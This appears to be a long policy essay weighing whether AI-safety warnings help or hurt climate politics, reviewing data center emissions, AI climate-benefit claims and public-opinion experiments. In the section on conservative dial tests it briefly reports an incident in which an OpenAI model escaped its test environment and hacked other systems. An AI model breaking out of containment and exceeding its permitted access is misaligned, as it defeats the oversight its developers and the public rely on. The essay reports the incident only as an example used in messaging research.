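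This risk already exists. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a social media campaign that accuses people who warn about AI of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas, and finds industry insiders and political groups amplifying it. Some conservatives are resisting. *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026), in The American Conservative, urges readers not to let polarization stop them from thinking carefully about AI.

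Haq's third responsibility is hard to reconcile with this advice. Climate is among the most partisan causes in America, so if prominent climate groups speak up for AI safety, it could look like one more item on the Democratic agenda. They might do better as part of a mixed coalition. Bracy describes a conference in New Orleans where people from across the "Bernie-to-Bannon" range, including clergy and bereaved parents, agreed on a Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bracy had never met about 97 percent of them before.

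Partnership with the industry has been even harder. The Rockefeller Foundation, a major climate funder, brought together Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the Sierra Club and others to negotiate a national agreement on data centers that would run on clean energy and benefit local economies. More than 100 green and progressive groups objected in November 2026, the Natural Resources Defense Council threatened to leave, and the organizers canceled a meeting, according to *Climate funders convened a data center forum. They triggered a reckoning* (2026), a POLITICO story reposted by the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition. A climate group can therefore lose allies by being too friendly to data centers as well as by opposing them.

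### Whether voters can hear two messages

Voters can at least distinguish between data centers and the electricity that runs them. In the 2026 campaign polls, a promise of clean energy turned net opposition to a local data center into net support, and battleground voters who disliked data centers still liked solar energy. But those polls were about data centers, so they give little idea of how people would react if the same campaigner warned them that AI could kill millions and then asked them to welcome a power line.

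People are most likely to confuse the messages on AI and clean energy when a clean project powers a data center. Campaigners who ask residents to fight a data center but accept the solar farm that will supply it are asking them to ignore the connection between the two. Haq reports that some communities already oppose clean projects because of this connection. A campaigner could answer that the solar farm will also serve homes, but only if that's true. Conditions might help, such as requiring the data center to pay for a separate clean supply, but residents would still see more panels and pylons because of AI.

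Data center campaigns can also draw attention away from AI itself. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders (2026; Nathan Sanders, not the senator) consider local complaints legitimate but worry that they obscure the power and political influence of AI companies. If so, a voter may form a firm opinion about a data center's water use but none about AI. That would make "slow this, speed that" safer for climate policy but less useful to people mainly concerned about catastrophic risk.

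A framing experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would show one randomly chosen group an argument for solar farms, and another the same argument with a warning about frontier AI added. If the second group were less willing to accept a solar farm, the warning would have reduced their support. Comparing that warning with one about data centers would show whether the loss of support comes from concern about AI or from concern about physical construction.

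### Whether limits on frontier AI would spare climate tools

Many of the AI tools that companies credit with helping the climate perform narrow tasks, such as classifying images, and are not frontier models. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that most concerned these "traditional" tools. It found no example of consumer generative systems, such as ChatGPT, producing a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. The evidence for the traditional tools was also weak: only 26 percent of the claims cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited nothing. Still, if the useful tools are mostly narrow ones, a limit on frontier AI might not affect them.

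How far it did so would depend on what the law limited. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that companies needed a license to train any model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A weather model that took 10<sup>22</sup>, one ten-thousandth as many, could use the same type of chip and would fall far below the threshold. But the gap might shrink. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the calculations, the government would have to lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. After four such improvements, the threshold would reach the weather model, and regulators would have to judge models by what they can do instead of by how many calculations their training took.

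A data center moratorium is less targeted, because the same chips can run chatbots and climate simulations. Fewer data centers would mean less computing for everyone, and a university forecasting team may be less able than an advertising company to pay higher prices. A limit that applied only to frontier training, however, could make computing cheaper for climate research, because AI companies already compete with scientists for chips.

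Shared models are a bigger difficulty than shared chips. Reading thousands of pages of environmental review, as Haq proposes, requires a general-purpose language model, and the same skill with text and code makes such a model useful to criminals. Any law that slowed improvements in the criminal uses would also slow them in environmental review. But a pause on training stronger models would still let a permitting office use today's models, so it would lose only whatever the next ones might have added.

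## How much climate policy depends on AI

Climate policy would benefit from a language model that reads environmental reviews, but that doesn't mean it depends on AI. If the world could not cut its emissions without advanced AI, climate campaigners who slowed AI down would directly damage their own cause, and AI companies would be among their most important allies. But if the world mainly needs solar panels, batteries and power lines, warnings about AI can hurt climate policy only indirectly, for instance by offending people who would otherwise help build them.

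For the rest of this decade, climate policy mainly needs solar panels, batteries and power lines. The IEA estimates that technology already on sale could deliver most of the emissions cuts required by 2030. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) make one of the most optimistic cases for AI in *Green and intelligent*, yet they expect AI to have very little effect on the adoption of solar and wind power, because both are already cheap and attractive. The latest push toward electric cars and heating has little to do with AI either. Evans quotes the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, who believes that the crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, is "turbocharging" electrification. Many governments now see electrification as a way to make their energy supplies more secure.

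AI could matter more after 2030. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. The IEA lowered that share to about 35 percent in its 2023 roadmap, which is still substantial. AI could also help before 2030 by reducing delays in deploying equipment that people already know how to make.

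### How AI could cut emissions

Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so they forecast how much power wind and solar farms will produce and keep other plants, often gas-fired, on standby in case the forecast is wrong. If a wind forecast could be 2 gigawatts too high, the operator needs about 2 gigawatts of backup. If a machine-learning model halves that error, about 1 gigawatt is enough, and the standby plants burn less gas. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that AI could raise the economic value of wind power by 20 percent in this way, though it was assessing its own technology.

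Software can also get more out of existing power lines. It can detect a failing transformer before an outage, or calculate from the weather how much current a line can safely carry, since a cold wind cools the wires. Operators can then move more clean power without waiting for new lines.

New wind and solar farms also have to wait for connection studies. Engineers simulate how a project's power would affect the surrounding grid, including when a nearby line fails, and may have to repeat the work if another project drops out of the queue. AI could check applications for missing data and estimate which of thousands of simulated failures need a full study. The benefit depends on how much sooner the project starts running. A 200-megawatt solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output generates 438,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it replaces gas power that emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide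 per megawatt-hour, connecting it a year earlier avoids about 175,000 tons. But if the study finds that the farm needs a new substation, the developer may still wait years for it to be built.

Researchers looking for better batteries can train a model on known compounds, then use it to propose new ones and predict which would be stable. Chemists then make and test the most promising candidates, so they waste less time on materials that fail. DeepMind's GNoME tool identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before. Turning one of these into a battery still requires a cheap way to make the material, proof that it lasts, and a factory.

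Geothermal plants turn underground heat into electricity at any hour, but many good sites show no sign of that heat on the surface, and drilling in the wrong place is expensive. A model can combine maps of rocks and faults with temperatures from existing wells to rank the places worth drilling. Haq also suggests using digital twins, detailed computer simulations of a plant, to find problems with a new type of plant before it is built.

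AI weather forecasts mostly help people adapt to a changing climate. They do little to reduce emissions, except when they help a grid operator save gas. Google's FloodHub, for example, predicts floods up to five days ahead and issues alerts in more than 80 countries. Like better hurricane forecasts, these alerts may give people time to leave, but they don't prevent the disaster. Stern and colleagues discuss forecasting as a benefit of AI but leave adaptation out of their estimate of emissions savings, which makes sense because lives saved can't be counted in tons of carbon dioxide.

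### Estimates of the savings

Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions in three sectors by 3.2 billion to 5.4 billion tons a year by 2035. They scored clean products on how affordable, attractive and easy to obtain they would be, with and without AI. They converted each score into a market share based on how similar technologies had spread. They also estimated how much more productive AI could make wind farms, solar farms and cars.

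| Sector | Saving in 2035, billion tons | Main assumption |
|---|---:|---|
| Power | 1.8 | AI gets up to 20% more output from wind and solar capacity |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | AI makes substitutes tastier and, at the high end, as cheap as the originals |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | AI mainly helps people share vehicles |
| Total | 3.2–5.4 | |

Food accounts for more than half of the savings at the high end. Reaching that level would require meat and dairy substitutes to take up to 50 percent of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI. AI may well find a protein with a better texture, but people would also have to change what they eat within nine years. Without the savings from food, the high estimate falls to about 2.4 billion tons.

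The power estimate is ambitious too. To achieve the full 20 percent gain, a wind farm that now averages 30 percent of its maximum output would have to average 36 percent. Software cannot increase the wind, so much of the gain would have to come from using electricity that grids now waste, and some grids waste little.

The study also leaves out the use of AI by polluting industries, such as oil companies that use it to find and extract more oil. It doesn't count rebound effects either, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. But the estimate covers only three sectors, so it misses any savings elsewhere.

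In *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (Jacobin, 2026), Noah Gordon counts Stern's team among economists without conflicts of interest. But six of its eight members list an affiliation with Systemiq, a consultancy that also holds the study's unpublished data. Stern had already argued that AI could contribute massively to the transition in *Green and intelligent* (2024), a guest post on Google's sustainability site that shares the study's main title. None of this shows the estimate is biased, but outsiders cannot fully check it.

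The IEA's figure is smaller. Its 2025 report on energy and AI includes a scenario in which companies everywhere adopt existing AI tools. According to OGN, an oil and gas trade magazine, these tools could save 1.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2035 in the sectors that use energy, such as industry, transport and buildings. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's broader estimate of around 5 percent of energy-related emissions. Even if every company adopted these tools, other measures would have to address the remaining 95 percent or so.

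Companies may not adopt AI tools that could cut emissions. The IEA warned in its chapter *AI and climate change* that nothing yet ensured widespread adoption, and that without it the tools' effect could be marginal. Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their largest barrier in the IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A shortage of data is another barrier, since open electricity data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's consumption.

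### The evidence that technology companies cite

Technology companies often answer complaints about their emissions by pointing to AI's climate benefits. For the critical review *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi collected 154 claims of such benefits in September and October 2025. The claims came from eight sources: two chapters of the IEA's report, the study by Stern's team, four publications by Microsoft or its staff, and Google's environmental report. Joshi recorded which type of AI each claim involved and the best evidence it cited.

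Only four of the claims, or 3 percent, involved consumer tools such as chatbots, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft paper. The other 150 were classed as traditional AI, a category that included chatbots trained on a narrow set of documents and 17 claims in which the exact type of AI was unclear.

Of the claims reviewed, 26 percent cited published research, 29 percent cited companies' own publications and 36 percent cited nothing. Most of the rest relied on news stories, institutions or unpublished papers. Campaign groups commissioned and published the review, and their press release, CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, called 74 percent of the claims "unproven". That figure includes every claim that did not cite a published paper, so it would include a company that measured its fuel savings correctly but reported them only on its website. Joshi counted citations but did not test whether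 the tools work or examine the mathematical models behind the IEA's and Stern's totals.

Joshi's checks of individual claims are more damaging. Google repeatedly claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Joshi traced this to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google also reported that its solar mapping tool would help partners avoid 6 million tons of emissions. But that figure included all the emissions avoided by the rooftop panels involved, even any panels that people would have installed without the tool. Even the IEA's claim that AI could prevent up to half of wasted building materials relied on the website of a company that estimates construction costs.

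These are good reasons to distrust the largest promises, especially those from companies that want to build more data centers. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do now, because the claims date from 2025 or earlier and general-purpose models have improved quickly since. Haq's proposal to speed up permit reviews, for instance, relies on a kind of AI that hardly appears in Joshi's sample.

### AI's own electricity and emissions

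Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the IEA. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent. The agency expected the total for all data centers to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the projection was roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours.

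AI's energy consumption is rising even though AI systems are becoming much more efficient. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and a simple text answer now takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. But people are also asking AI to make videos and carry out long tasks as an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer.

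The effect of data centers on emissions depends on where their electricity comes from. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that gas will supply around 60 percent of the power for American data centers in 2030 and coal nearly half of the power for AI data centers in China. In the European Union, renewables will supply around 70 percent. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70 percent, each unit of power will produce about 15 percent less CO₂, which is not enough to offset the growth in demand.

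Data centers are still a small part of the world's energy problem. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings contributed more than data centers to the growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). The IEA expects data centers to emit around 350 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions.

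The effect can be much larger in particular places. Joshi points out that Duke Energy, an American utility, plans to keep several coal plants open longer, largely because of demand from data centers. In Australia, the official climate adviser weakened its recommended targets for 2035 partly because of data center growth. Data centers also compete with electric cars and heating for grid capacity, an effect that isn't counted in the data centers' own emissions.

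The off-grid gas plants proposed in the United States could make the total much worse. Haq cites data from the research firm Cleanview that puts their capacity at more than 115 gigawatts, but developers will probably build only some of them. The IEA expects on-site gas plants with a capacity of 15 to 27 gigawatts to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. The agency's satellite tracking showed that only about a fifth of American projects had started clearing land or building. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders jumped 70 percent in 2025.

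Off-grid gas plants totaling 115 gigawatts could add roughly 240 million to 310 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, not far below what the IEA expects all the world's data centers to emit in 2035. This estimate assumes that the data centers run at full power all year and that the plants emit 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. It also uses the IEA's calculation that an off-grid data center needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand to guarantee a reliable supply, so the plants could serve about 68 to 88 gigawatts of demand. With 15 to 27 gigawatts of plants, the same calculation gives 30 million to 75 million tons.

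### Savings and added emissions in 2035

The IEA and Stern's team both conclude that AI could cut more emissions than data centers add. The table compares their figures for 2035 in millions of tons. It sets the IEA's 2025 savings estimate against both its 2026 projection for data centers and the 500 million tons that IEA authors gave in RiEnergia for a future in which people adopt AI rapidly. The last row uses the least favorable combination of estimates from Stern's team, which also counts greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

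| Estimate for 2035 | Possible savings | Added by data centers | Net saving | Share of savings needed to break even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IEA, expected growth | 1,400 | 350 | 1,050 | 25% |
| IEA, rapid growth | 1,400 | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| Stern and colleagues, least favorable | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% |

The last column is the most useful because nobody knows how much of the possible savings will happen. Under the IEA's expected growth, AI would help the climate if companies achieved more than a quarter of the possible savings. That seems possible but far from certain, given the IEA's own warning about adoption. The break-even share would rise to 47 percent if the proposed off-grid gas plants in the United States added another 310 million tons, the high end of the rough calculation above. However, the IEA's 350 million tons probably already includes some of those plants.

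The comparison exaggerates what AI adds because it counts all the emissions of data centers, including those from storing files and streaming videos. But it leaves out economic growth. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3 percent of the energy the world's consumers use in 2035, while growth driven by AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 percent. The extra demand could cancel out much of the saving or exceed it. The effect on emissions would then depend mainly on how clean the energy was, and governments can influence that whether or not they encourage AI.

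Even if AI helped the climate overall, some data centers might not. Most of the claimed benefits come from traditional AI, but Joshi cites projections by Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, in which generative AI uses six to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

### Whether AI will solve climate change

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes a much bigger promise. In a September 2026 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted by Jacobin, Huang accepted that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years. But he argued that it had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and told listeners who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". He did not know which technology would make the move possible, and mentioned solar, nuclear and hydropower among the possibilities. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies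 want, so Huang would profit if people took his advice, whatever happened to the climate.

Other technology leaders have been more specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI could design a perfect battery. Anthropic's Dario Amodei hopes for carbon removal, clean energy technology and lab-grown meat. The investor Reid Hoffman thinks AI could help people develop fusion power.

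Andrew Beebe, who invests in climate technology, makes a more careful case in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). He concedes that the data center boom's emissions are a worse problem than its financial cost. Google's emissions in 2024 were more than 50 percent higher than five years earlier, even though it worked harder than its rivals to buy clean power. Beebe still thinks the benefits justify the risks, and complains that climate investors have talked almost entirely about AI's demand for electricity. One of his examples is a 17-week Google trial on 2,400 transatlantic flights, which was part of an effort to reduce contrails, the trails of cloud behind aircraft that can trap heat. As a climate investor, Beebe has an interest too, since he stands to gain if more money goes to companies that use AI for climate work. But a trial on real flights is better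 evidence than Huang's confidence in inventions that nobody can yet identify.

Gordon argues that technological progress may not change politics fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. He accepts that AI could bring extraordinary breakthroughs well before 2050, and he does not accuse people like Huang of dishonesty. He compares Huang's promise to the work of the economist William Nordhaus, whose climate model assumed that a future technology would be able to replace all fossil fuels. Such assumptions make waiting look cheaper than it is. Surveys could test whether they also make the public less willing to act.

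Gordon thinks AI would probably have to come under public control before it could solve the problem, because even well-meaning companies fear falling behind if they slow down. That seems too strong. Solar power became cheap in a market economy, and cheaper technology can weaken political resistance by giving people who don't care about the climate a reason to buy it. A much better battery could do the same. But public control might help direct computing toward uses that cut emissions rather than the most profitable ones.

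Gordon is more convincing about the obstacles to building. Even Haq, who is much more enthusiastic about AI, believes that process holds back cheap wind, solar and storage more than technology does. AI can shorten some of that process, particularly in offices with too few people to read all the documents, but it cannot decide who pays for a power line between two states or make a county accept one. Those decisions still require votes in legislatures and the consent of people who live nearby, and AI companies can help win them only by using their money and influence in politics.

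## What warnings about AI do to public opinion

If warnings about AI made people care less about the climate, or dislike new technology in general, the public would be less likely to accept climate policy. The 2026 elections could not show whether this happens, but framing experiments can test it directly.

Several experiments have tested warnings about AI. In the largest, people who read about a possible AI catastrophe remained just as concerned about the harms AI causes now. But almost nobody has asked whether such warnings change people's views on climate policy.

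### Headlines about extinction

Many critics of AI companies believe that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out chance results afterwards.

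In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

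The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed average ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
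| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem only modestly more plausible. The increase of 0.28 is 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale. When the June participants answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction.

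The only sign of distraction came in the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, a drop of 0.42. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Even after reading about extinction, participants still saw present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

So progressives who warn about catastrophe probably don't make the public less concerned about biased software or lost jobs. But participants in the experiments read only five headlines, while a movement may repeat its warnings for years. Institutions may also react differently from individuals. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislative committee has limited time for hearings, so the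 more it spends on superintelligence, the less it has for software used in hiring, however concerned the public is about both.

### Longer warnings

People can change their minds about AI considerably when they read or hear more than a few headlines. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards the readers were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. Surprisingly, the evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

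The researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. Some readers may have guessed what the packet was for and answered accordingly. The questions about safety testing were also worded differently the second time, which may explain part of that change. Another 718 people read more neutral articles about AI, some of which described it in human terms, as something that thinks and decides. This wording made little difference to their opinions, which suggests that a warning's claims matter more than its style.

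An even larger change followed a Harvard talk on AI's existential risk. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), listeners' median estimate of the risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 percent. But people who attend such talks are unusual, since half of these listeners already put the risk at 50 percent or more. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

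These results support the first step of the argument that a green future needs confidence in technology. A long warning can make people think worse of AI, at least briefly. The argument also requires that they think worse of batteries and solar panels, which neither study tested.

### Which warnings make people want to act

People may believe a warning and still not act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

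The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of appearances. In a made-up example, a message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score 700 ÷ 3,500, or 20 percent.

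Of the six topics, messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk rose to fourth among people aged 18 to 24, but it was last or second to last in most other groups. Mental health might have ranked higher without one unpopular message about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real.

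Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and the cost of living made the threat to jobs feel immediate. Children's safety concerns people in both parties, and focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers whose suicides the news had connected with chatbots. The researchers give three psychological reasons for extinction's poor showing:

- people avoid reminders of their own death;
- they underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so rapid progress in AI seems unrealistic;
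- they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

Other research supports each of these, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that they explain reactions to AI.

The ranking can help a campaigner choose one message for a leaflet, but it cannot show that a warning about extinction puts people off. Each question has one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. Some messages would therefore score below zero even if all of them made people more willing to sign a petition, and some would score above zero even if none of them did. Testing whether a warning puts people off would require a control group that read no message.

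The test also did not measure whether people would act. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore produce fewer petition signatures than its score suggests.

The test also compared present harms with catastrophe less neatly than the paper's title implies. A warning that AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, which is also a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality, a present harm. The weapon warning appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may respond better to a catastrophe with a familiar cause than to extinction in the abstract.

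Conservatives in focus groups in the summer of 2026 wanted something concrete in warnings about AI. The consultancy Engagious had liberals and conservatives react to scripts about AI as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

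The groups were small, and the consultancy changed other parts of the script between July and August, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test before the incident, when fewer real events supported warnings about AI escaping control, so the same messages might rank differently today.

The July groups supported specific rules for AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which was less successful. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not believe that AI would solve its own energy problem. The public might also doubt progressives who dropped their warnings and praised AI instead.

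### Who wants AI regulated

Most people in recent surveys want governments to regulate AI. In June 2026, 86 percent of likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). But the institute, an advocacy group, asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people agree with almost anything that sounds sensible. Support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the institute described it.

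Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, as were older, richer and more educated people. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government or technology companies made a significant difference. In an experiment within the survey, people chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations and were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety ahead of innovation.

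In a 2023 American survey, perceived risk also predicted support for restrictions better than any other factor did. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used seven-point scales to measure 1,099 people's support for slowing AI down and for banning the most advanced kinds. Among people alike in age, politics, trust and several other respects, those who rated AI's risk 1.6 points higher typically scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI down and 1 point higher on support for bans. People who trusted AI itself more tended to support both measures less.

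The surveys found different links between trust in government and support for restricting AI, partly because they measured trust differently. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more were somewhat keener on restrictions, but their measure combined general trust with the belief that governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks regulation cannot work has little reason to ask for it. When the researchers looked at general trust alone, without adjusting for other factors, people who trusted government more were less keen on slowing AI down, probably because they also tended to trust AI companies.

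Their findings on ideology differ too. Using 2023 data from Germany, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found in *Understanding support for AI regulation* that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needs regulation at all. A voter on the right may accept that it does and still dislike the proposed law. If that is common, progressives can expect conservatives to agree with a general warning about AI, but to agree less about the remedy.

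These surveys show that people who fear AI also tend to support regulating it, but they don't show that frightening people about AI would increase that support. People who already want governments to control large companies may come to see AI as dangerous because large companies make it. A bad experience at work could also produce both attitudes. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment doesn't settle this, because it randomly varied the regulations people saw and not how dangerous they thought AI was.

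### Whether one fear displaces another

A climate campaigner might still worry that warnings about AI will draw concern away from climate change. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited attention and emotional energy, so they worry less about older dangers when a new one becomes prominent. Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Later research found that the 2008 recession displaced some concern about climate change, and that people expressed this partly by doubting that the problem was real or serious.

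The pandemic was a much harder test of the idea that people can only worry about so much at once. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. If worry were strictly limited, concern about the climate should have fallen sharply.

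Concern about climate change barely changed. Three of four measures of how serious people considered it showed no significant difference. The fourth, the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. On most questions about whether climate change was real and caused by people, respondents had become very slightly more convinced. Even during lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33 percent thought the opposite.

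People talked about climate change much less, though. The share of British tweets with a known location that included the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent before the pandemic to 0.064 percent from March to August 2020. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many Britons, one they can set aside for a while without losing it. They also note that climate strikes and Australian wildfires came between the two surveys and could have raised concern enough to hide some decline caused by the pandemic.

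Other evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. But some psychologists expect fear of one danger to spread to others, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls the affect-generalization hypothesis. Consistent with this, *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* found that people who were more emotionally affected by the pandemic also saw climate change as a greater risk, though this may be because anxious people worry more about everything.

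Even the Covid-19 pandemic did little to reduce British concern about the climate, so a warning about future AI seems unlikely to reduce it much. Such a warning is more likely to draw attention away from climate campaigns. People who are still concerned about the climate but busy with something else may not attend a hearing about a wind farm, for example, when campaigners need them there.

In 2025, people were not yet worried enough about AI for it to displace much concern about other problems. In a June survey by Trippenbach's organization, the Seismic Foundation, about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. AI's rapid progress and the fight over data centers may have narrowed the gap since.

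In the same survey, Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group who worry about both AI and climate change. They call this group World Guardians and estimate that it includes 31.2 million people in the five countries. World Guardians are more worried about climate change than average, expect AI to make it worse, and are the most likely of any group to say that AI needs more regulation. They also vote and sign petitions. A climate organization that warned about AI would be telling these supporters something many of them already believe.

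That doesn't quite rule out displacement. Suppose Anna rates her worry about the climate at 8 out of 10 and about AI at 6, while Ben's ratings are 3 and 2. Anna worries more than Ben about both. But if she then reads a frightening article about AI, her climate rating might fall to 7 as her AI rating rises to 8. To detect that change, researchers would have to survey people before and after they read the article, or randomly assign who reads it.

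The survey also found 20.2 million "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI avidly and trust it more than most people, but are very worried about losing their jobs to it. They join protests much more often than average. People who fear that warnings about AI drive away technology enthusiasts may underestimate how many enthusiasts share the concern, at least about jobs.

A forum post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, cites Hoes and Gilardi's result and argues that people should generally assume it is false when someone claims that one worry distracts from another. That may be right for different worries about AI, since an article about one danger can easily remind readers of others. But climate change is a separate subject, and an article about AI won't necessarily remind anyone of it.

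### The closest experiment so far

No published experiment appears to have shown people a warning about AI and then measured their support for climate policy or clean energy in general. The closest study is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. Others read that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings, and a control group read neither text. All of them then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100.

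The warning about energy use raised pessimism about AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, but support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 5 points. People can evidently accept a warning without changing their policy views much.

The warning also lowered support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling equipment by 6 points. This is the only experimental evidence that caution about AI might harm a goal of climate policy, and it is weak. The effect was significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Because the question specified "AI-enabled" equipment, people may have objected to the AI rather than the subsidy. Asking about an ordinary heat pump would have been a better test. The warning did not significantly reduce interest in buying a thermostat that uses AI.

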